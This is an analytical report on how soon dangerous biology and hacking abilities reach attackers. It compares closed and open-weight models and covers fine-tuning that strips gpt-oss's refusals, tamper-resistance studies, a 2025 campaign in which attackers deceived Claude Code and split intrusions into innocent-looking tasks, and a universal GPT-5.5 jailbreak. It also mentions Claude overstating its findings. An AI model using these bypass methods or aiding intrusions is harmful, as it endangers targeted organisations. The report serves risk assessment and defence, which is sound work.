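The most detailed government report on a recent open-weight model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, and the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a lag of about six months. The report gives no such comparison for biology.

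CAISI's biology benchmark tests safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI states that the benchmark measures "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed wrong answer could score as well as a correct one. The closest thing to an ability score is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Scores this high barely distinguish the models, so they don't show that the lag between closed and open-weight models is zero.

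SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared models' biology skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, a rough estimate that covers both fields together. Refusals make such a lag hard for outsiders to measure. GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. When refusals lower a closed model's score, the gap in capability looks smaller than it is.

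A proper measurement of the lag between closed and open-weight models would give both the same unpublished biology tasks, with the closed model's safeguards off and the open-weight model's refusals trained away. This requires the closed developer's help, which may be why OpenAI's 2025 test of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, came closest. Open-weight developers also have little reason to measure the lag when they can compare their models with other open-weight ones. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its new Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. Such a trial can show whether Beam adds to the existing danger, but not how long that danger took to spread from closed models to open-weight ones. The trial was also too small to produce statistically significant results.

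General ability is a rough proxy for biology skill. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, eight and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5 with the High protections for biology. If biology skill follows general ability, anyone could by then download a model about as capable as those that had worried the two companies in 2025. This is a guess, since the index mostly tests other things, and it could be wrong by months in either direction.

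### Whether a protected capability has arrived

One can argue that a dangerous capability arrives only when someone can use it freely, and that crossing a threshold with working safeguards in place is only a warning. The public learned in May 2025 that a model might be able to help a novice, but a novice could not get weeks of detailed help from it. Anthropic's account of the threat supports this argument, because safeguards that fail for a day at a time may still stop a project that takes months.

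But the argument works only if every closed model at that level has such safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI tested two other closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests. An attacker can choose the least protected model, so the window may end before any open-weight model catches up.

There is similar evidence from 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices a choice of leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. This suggests that safeguards across the industry were not blocking much general help with sensitive biology. It doesn't show that the ASL-3 classifiers failed, since only 11% of participants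 used Claude Opus 4, and the classifiers block a much narrower range of material.

A different reply is that the 2025 models may not have had the capability at all, because a model that answers test questions well does not necessarily help a novice in a laboratory. Two controlled studies published in February 2026 are relevant, but their results differed greatly.

Zhang and colleagues studied work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on eight sets of problems for up to 13 hours. With AI models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored even higher alone, so the novices were not using their full capability.

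*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study of 153 novices in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got no protocols and had to work out which materials to use. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

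That does not prove the models were useless, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect, a limitation *BioTIER* (2026) also points out. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The top of that interval is just under the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable, though Anthropic's trial scored written plans and this one counted successful experiments.

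The results most likely differ because laboratory work takes more than correct answers. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to do things by hand. The models also made mistakes that graduate students might catch but novices could not, such as recommending the wrong materials for a DNA assembly task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices do, as OpenAI's experts had also thought. If so, trials with novices may miss the people the models help most.

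The laboratory result also applies only to models from mid-2025. The review cites newer evidence that frontier models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus, but this tests the models' instructions, not what a novice can do with them. No later laboratory trial of comparable size has settled that question. The earlier trials compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had only eight and ten participants.

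Hong and colleagues tested the generation of models that Anthropic and OpenAI had been unsure about, and published their results nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4. Given an average lag of four to six months, a government that waited for a demonstration before preparing would probably have had no time left, even if the trial had found a large effect. The date when a capability can no longer be ruled out is therefore a more useful starting point for planning, despite the false alarms.

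However, the end date has to meet the same standard as the start date. Counting from when a closed model might be dangerous until an open-weight model has demonstrably helped a novice makes the window far too long. If "not ruled out" is the standard for both dates and general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, the window opened in May 2025 and had closed by about April 2026. If both dates require a laboratory demonstration, the trial gives no sign that the window had opened by the summer of 2025.

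## gpt-oss: an open model tested after its refusals were trained away

An end date that meets the same standard as the start date requires testing an open-weight model as an attacker would use it. OpenAI ran such a test on its own model gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, before publishing the weights on 5 August. Its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with existing open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

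### The best an attacker could make of the weights

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Meta and Google, mostly reported how often the released model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will change the model before using it. On one of their tests, a set of long questions about the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused, but after fine-tuning it beat the experts. Anyone who measured the lag using the released model would have concluded that it lacked this capability on the day the weights came out.

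One can write the quantity of interest as a maximum:

worst-case capability = max over *m* of score(*m*(*w*))

Here *w* stands for the published weights and *m* for any modification the attacker has the resources to make, including extra training and added tools. Testing the model as shipped involves no modification, so the score is only a lower limit on the worst case. A fine-tuning test raises that limit, but someone may still find a more effective modification.

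The answer also depends on the attacker's money and skill. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Some of the training rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% while its general abilities held up. The rest aimed to add skill, using biology data and a web browser for one version and 264 hacking-competition challenges for another.

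OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields, which made it a useful comparison. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse, so refusals lowered neither model's score. This version was meant to approximate what an attacker might get from the closed model through jailbreaks.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of the four main tests. The table combines the comparisons by Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

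| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference | Better than about 20% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 | Better than a strong individual (63%), worse than the experts' consensus (80%) |
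| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Worse than the median expert (42%) |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better | Worse than a strong individual (36.4%) |

The model card covers a slightly different version of gpt-oss and reports that o3 scored higher on the second test as well. SecureBio ran four more sets of biology questions. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser. However, the model card says that SecureBio's wider assessment placed gpt-oss below o3 "in overall reliability and depth".

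Under worst-case conditions, an open-weight model had come close in biology to o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, in April 2025. But o3 was no longer OpenAI's most worrying model. The company had applied its High protections to ChatGPT agent in July, and gpt-oss did not reach the High level. This fits the rough estimate that the biology window stayed open until about April 2026.

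The gains in hacking were much smaller. Training raised the model's score on professional-level competition challenges, but the increase was within the margin of error, and the model card lists the score as three percentage points below o3's. No model completed any of OpenAI's five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing multi-step attacks, without help. Wallace and colleagues tried other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four points.

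An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for a well-funded group searching published source code for flaws on its own computers, but that many attempts to break into a live system would probably be noticed.

The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so the modified model's hacking results were nearly the same as the original's. In biology, testing the two models could lead to opposite conclusions.

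### The decision to publish

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biology skills of open-weight models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On the second question, OpenAI found that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored close to gpt-oss.

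That second finding depended partly on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek-R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and according to the model card they were good enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. The case for publishing grew stronger within weeks because other companies had published first. If every developer reasons this way, open-weight models can pass a dangerous level in a series of small steps without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend also considering a model's absolute level of danger.

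They also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. This supports OpenAI's decision, but it leaves the worst case for the models already in circulation unmeasured. With the same fine-tuning, Kimi K2 might have done better than gpt-oss.

The margin below the High threshold may have been thin. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and reported that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests. The fourth, ProtocolQA, therefore seemed especially important for deciding whether a model was High. Yet ChatGPT agent had also scored below the median expert on protocol errors, and OpenAI applied the High protections to it anyway. The better argument for releasing gpt-oss was that it was generally weaker than o3.

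OpenAI could respond to its doubts about ChatGPT agent by adding classifiers and monitoring. With an open-weight model, the comparable precaution would have been to delay or cancel the release. A "not ruled out" standard is therefore much more restrictive for open-weight models, although mistakes with them are harder to correct.

Outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to OpenAI's thresholds for biology. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not disclose them. METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Of METR's 17 recommendations, OpenAI counts nine as adopted and METR counts eight. The recommendations included extra checks on ProtocolQA and training data closer to what that test measures,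 and OpenAI added both.

### Removing a refusal and adding a skill

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to train away the refusals, and a small number of examples can be enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make this harder. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack such defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights).

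Adding a skill the model lacks takes more work, because the attacker needs examples of the skill, people who understand it, and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Wallace and colleagues had all of these and still gained little. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. In cybersecurity, where browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time, the extra training made almost no difference.

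This suggests that an amateur with a browser and a copy of gpt-oss stripped of its refusals had most of what a well-funded team could get from the model. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to reason and use tools, which left less for an attacker to gain from further training. A model whose developer had done less of this training might improve more.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can remove a model's refusals once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The larger gpt-oss model, which Wallace and colleagues studied, runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware, and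 Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

They also cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between an intact model and one with its safeguards removed grows with the model's size. If that continues, testing models as shipped will become more misleading as open-weight models improve.

### Protections that stay in the weights

Some developers and researchers have tried to build protections that survive fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, against nine kinds of tampering. *TamperBench* looked for attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request but be useless to an attacker.

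At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, including the hardened ones. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. The models were small, with at most about eight billion weights, and the score measures willingness to help more than dangerous knowledge.

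A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final phase to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons.

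O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Training on unrelated text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material.

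The 10,000-step attack took little money or time, running for about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training text. The collection they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and it was fairly harmless. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore force an attacker to teach the model a skill, not just remove its refusals. Casper and colleagues don't expect more than this from any protection in published weights, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any such protection.

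Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that an attacker supplies while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

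O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds less when a person could find the same text with the same search tool. This is reasonable for simple facts, but a model may also help a novice understand and combine the search results. The browser was one of the two main sources of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so the weakness matters in practice.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals trained away in both, the two models scored similarly in biology, so the filtering had little apparent benefit. A likely reason is that a model can still learn most of the facts in a dataset from half of it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed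 nearly everything their filter caught.

The difference in scale may also matter. gpt-oss has 117 billion weights and was trained on trillions of tokens, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens and were not competitive even with others of their size. It is unknown whether thorough filtering would work as well near the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of protections for open-weight models as a key gap in the evidence.

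Filtering works best on precise knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. It seems to do little against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests, because neither depends on particular facts. Casper and colleagues do not settle whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need similar skills. Moonshot did later filter cyber data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, however.

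### What the gpt-oss test could have missed

Wallace and colleagues measured what one company could do with gpt-oss in mid-2025, and they give several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had improved results by having a model delegate parts of a task to other AI agents. An attacker might also put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

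METR also notes that OpenAI's assumed attacker did not cover a better-resourced organisation that increases the model's dangerous capabilities by accident. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publish the new weights.

Even a perfect test in August 2025 could have gone out of date, because new techniques can improve models already in circulation, as Toner warned. Most of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early, which better software around the model can partly correct. Casper and colleagues call such untapped ability a "capability overhang" and consider it poorly understood in open-weight models. The warning window could therefore end long after a model's publication, when someone builds a good enough tool for it.

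Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its developer materially changes its training, tools or form of release. If the weights are already public, retesting can serve only to warn defenders.

This objection applies more to open-weight models as a group than to gpt-oss. By the spring of 2026, Kimi K2.6 was well ahead of gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index, and an attacker with a better tool would probably use it with the stronger model. Testing the best open-weight model with current tools would therefore be more useful than testing gpt-oss again.

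### Whether later releases had the same test

In the journal version of their survey, published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Several organisations now want such tests to be standard. AISI recommends measuring the worst case under adversarial fine-tuning. A July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls on developers to check how well a model's guardrails resist removal before releasing the model.

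Tse and colleagues call the fine-tuning test "a necessary step". Their support is notable because they work for Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a closed one, because it has fewer protections.

It is unclear whether Z.ai has met this standard itself. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe that release but don't specify whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous.

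Government tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 don't show the worst case either. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, and AISI made no special effort to bring out the model's best performance. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models as a result. In cybersecurity, the error from leaving refusal training in place is probably small, because refusals barely interfered with AISI's tests. In biology, the error could be much larger, as it was for gpt-oss on the weapons questions.

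## Attacks run through safeguarded closed models

An attacker does not need to wait for an open-weight model if a closed one already helps. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used accounts on Anthropic's service, so both the model's refusal training and Anthropic's monitoring applied to them.

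### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful. People chose the targets, and Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected login details and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It could work for hours between human decisions, which were mostly about whether to go on to the next stage. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

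Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers deceived it about who they were and what the work was for, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate. Monitoring worked better, though it caught the attackers late. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic wrote that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days the company traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and affected organisations. It also improved its cyber classifiers. Anthropic did not disclose how long the attackers had been active before it noticed them, although that largely determines how much the bans achieved.

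Several security specialists criticized the report. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check their own systems, and Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt". A consultant quoted by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". The Debrief pointed out that Anthropic had named no victims, released no logs or full prompts, and not explained how it traced the group to China, whose foreign ministry rejected the accusation. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China.

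PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the 80 to 90% figure and wanted to see logs. It is also unclear what the figure measures. In one of Anthropic's sample sequences, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The human share of the time was therefore between 1% and 14%, while Anthropic estimates the human share of the effort at 10 to 20%.

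The exact percentage matters little for dating the capability, since a model that did half the work would still have been useful. It matters more whether a well-resourced state group needed the model at all. The group used mostly standard open-source tools. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so people had to check the results. A month before Anthropic's report, OpenAI (2025) had described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities. The campaign fits that description, and is good evidence that attackers had gained speed and scale but weak evidence that they could now break into systems they couldn't before.

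Even so, it undermines the usual way of measuring warning time. If the capability is running most of an intrusion through an AI agent, the first known misuse came about two months before Anthropic's November report made it public, so a warning window that starts with the report has a negative length. Anthropic had described a less automated set of intrusions that summer, but this gave defenders only weeks of warning. The lag between closed and open-weight models did not protect the first victims, because the attackers used a closed model.

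### Who was getting help in 2026

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

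That rise is hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it, and their sample may not be typical because they picked accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. A high score also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded. Their breakdown by task is more informative. Of the 832 account holders, 574 used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 54 used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered. Many more attackers had therefore received useful help with preparation than with the live stages of a break-in.

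By the summer of 2026, individuals were also running campaigns of the kind Anthropic had attributed to a state group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking espionage group included two undergraduates, and one of its automated programmes found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment, all previously unknown, in one month. Anyone can now download attack software that does much of the coordination the 2025 state group had built for itself.

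This report addresses some of the earlier complaints. It lists technical indicators for several of the groups, and in July 2026 Microsoft had independently described a delivery method used by one of them, a Russian espionage operation. Outsiders still rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much the model contributed. Anthropic writes that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that the change was in how much labour they took.

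Google has found a case that looks more like a new ability. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's developer. This one bypassed the second step of a login, though the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google's discovery may have prevented this. Google was confident from the style of the code that an AI model had helped. It did not think the model was its own Gemini, and it did not name another, so the exploit can't show when any particular model, open or closed, gained this skill.

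The misuse reports suggest different dates for different attackers. A state group could run most of an intrusion through Claude by September 2025, and a lone activist could do so by the spring of 2026. By then, going by AISI's lag of four to seven months for cyber skills, the public would have had an open-weight model about as good at hacking as the Claude models of September. The activist used Claude anyway, perhaps because the newer versions were better or because stolen access was less trouble than renting hardware. Other attackers may have switched to downloaded models, but Anthropic would not have seen this.

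The reports also contain little information about the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models the attackers used. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. If Anthropic's monitoring missed nothing important, attackers were getting help from models somewhat behind the frontier.

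### The test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

Misuse reports show that some attackers get past safeguards, but seldom how much effort this took. One test of GPT-5.5 measured that effort. OpenAI released the model in April 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described it as nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release.

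In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single bypass that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in long tasks where the model acts on its own, and it took six hours of expert work to develop.

The bypass had to defeat several protections. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests, and it screened conversations about cybersecurity with a two-stage system like the one it used for biology. It reserves some advanced help, such as large-scale searches for flaws, for users who have verified their identity and joined a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The refusal training alone was imperfect. On difficult requests drawn from real traffic, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's cyber policy 92.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of these requests were harmless, so some of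 the errors may have been needless refusals.

OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem in the copy it received. Other outside testers had also found serious jailbreaks, and OpenAI states that the launch version blocked all the ones the company had verified. Blocking known attacks doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one. Later models may take longer to jailbreak, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handles adversarial requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

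Six hours is very little for a state group or a professional criminal. It would stop many amateurs, but only until someone shared the bypass. A universal bypass takes expert work once, and many people can then use it until the developer closes it. Misuse is probably harder to block in hacking than in biology, because a classifier as broad as Anthropic's biology classifiers would lock out many security staff.

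If the safeguards at launch were no stronger than the ones AISI tested, a skilled attacker could have had GPT-5.5's help with hacking on the day it came out. But the six hours cover only the search for a bypass, which the attacker would then have had to use from an account that OpenAI was monitoring.

### What monitoring still does

The main reply to the claim that the window had already closed is that a developer can detect, stop and count misuse of a closed model. Anthropic could warn the organisations that the 2025 group had attacked, and it updated its classifiers in response to Guru and colleagues' findings. OpenAI can put a suspicious account under tighter blocking, ask its owner for verification, or ban it. Nobody can do any of this with downloaded weights.

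An OpenAI case that was not about hacking illustrates the difference. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same person later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it. The reports also described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI banned the account, but the ban could not affect the local models, which OpenAI learned about only because someone who worked with them also used ChatGPT.

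Some attackers keep using monitored models even when they could run local ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts. A downloaded model could probably have written the posts just as well, and OpenAI could not determine why the operators had not used one. As long as some attackers use monitored models, monitoring also helps show what the others may be doing.

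But monitoring has to be fast to prevent harm, and it often isn't. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, and criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks. Activity on a stolen key looks like the rightful owner's, and the owner is billed for it. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from first access to mass data theft within hours. Anthropic eventually banned these attackers, but too late for many of their victims.

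Attackers can also recover from account bans more easily than before. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using software that registers new accounts automatically, and tools that pool many accounts from several AI companies. An attacker with such a pool loses little when one account is banned. A developer can count only the misuse it detects on its own service, so the criminals' zero-day exploit may not appear in any company's total.

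### Arrival as a matter of degree

The disagreement is easier to handle if arrival is a quantity instead of a day. How far a capability has arrived depends on who can get past the safeguards, what share of their requests then get useful answers, what it costs them, and how long they last before a ban. For one group of attackers:

useful days = days of access × share of work that gets useful answers

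Suppose that 100 groups want to use a model for hacking over 90 days. If the model is closed, 20 of them get past the safeguards. Each has access for ten days before it is banned, then spends 20 days getting back in. Half of its work gets useful answers while it has access, so each group has three spells of access with five useful days in each. If the model is open-weight and equally capable, only 80 groups have the hardware and skill to run it, but they face no bans and have removed its refusals.

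| Invented figures for 90 days | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that get useful help | 20 | 80 |
| Useful days per group | 15, in spells of 5 | 90 |
| Intrusions completed, at 2 useful days each | 120 | 3,600 |
| Larger projects completed, at 10 useful days each | 0 | 720 |

The safeguards in this example prevent about 97% of the two-day intrusions that the open-weight model would allow, so publishing the weights would do far more harm. But 120 organisations have still suffered a break-in, and for them the window closed before anyone published the weights. The usual view is right about the ten-day projects, for which the window stays open until the weights come out.

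The zero in the table depends on each ban wiping out a group's progress. If the groups can save their work and resume it from a new account, each has 15 useful days in total. That is enough for one larger project each, so the 20 groups complete 20 projects. Real attackers do save their work. The 2025 espionage group had Claude keep detailed records, which made it easier to resume after interruptions, and the Chinese-speaking group of 2026 stored target lists and stolen login details between sessions.

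Faster detection would help more. If a ban came after three days instead of ten, each spell would contain only one and a half useful days, so no group could finish even a two-day intrusion without carrying work over. After releasing a model, a developer can therefore delay a capability's arrival by improving its monitoring, or bring it forward by leaving a known bypass open.

An arrival date for a closed model is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the attacker and the task. September 2025 is the latest defensible date for a state group that wants to automate ordinary break-ins, but the misuse reports don't establish a date for an amateur who wants to find and exploit unknown flaws reliably.

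To do better, defenders would need real values in place of the invented ones. The public evidence consists of a few individual cases, such as the six hours for GPT-5.5 and the three weeks on a stolen key. Developers could help by regularly publishing the typical time between an account's first harmful request and its ban. They can calculate this time from their logs for every attacker they catch.

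## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability announced before public release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities and gave the model only to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, rather than releasing it to everyone and watching for misuse. Disclosure, defenders' access and general release therefore have separate dates, and there are figures for what defenders did with their early access.

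### Who could use the model, and when

After early signs in training pointed to an unusually capable model, Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting its staff use it widely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got the first early version on 24 February, and some outside pilot users also tried early versions. The model could find and exploit zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided against a general release. Its safety policy did not require that decision, so no capability threshold marks the date the capability arrived, as one had for biology in 2025.

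The announcement followed on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations, restricted the model to cybersecurity work, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so defenders' access began before public disclosure.

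| Date in 2026 | Weeks since first internal use | Who could use the model or its successors |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | 6 | About 50 partner organisations |
| 2 June | 14 | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | 15 | Anyone, as Claude Fable 5 with safeguards; Glasswing partners, as Claude Mythos 5 |
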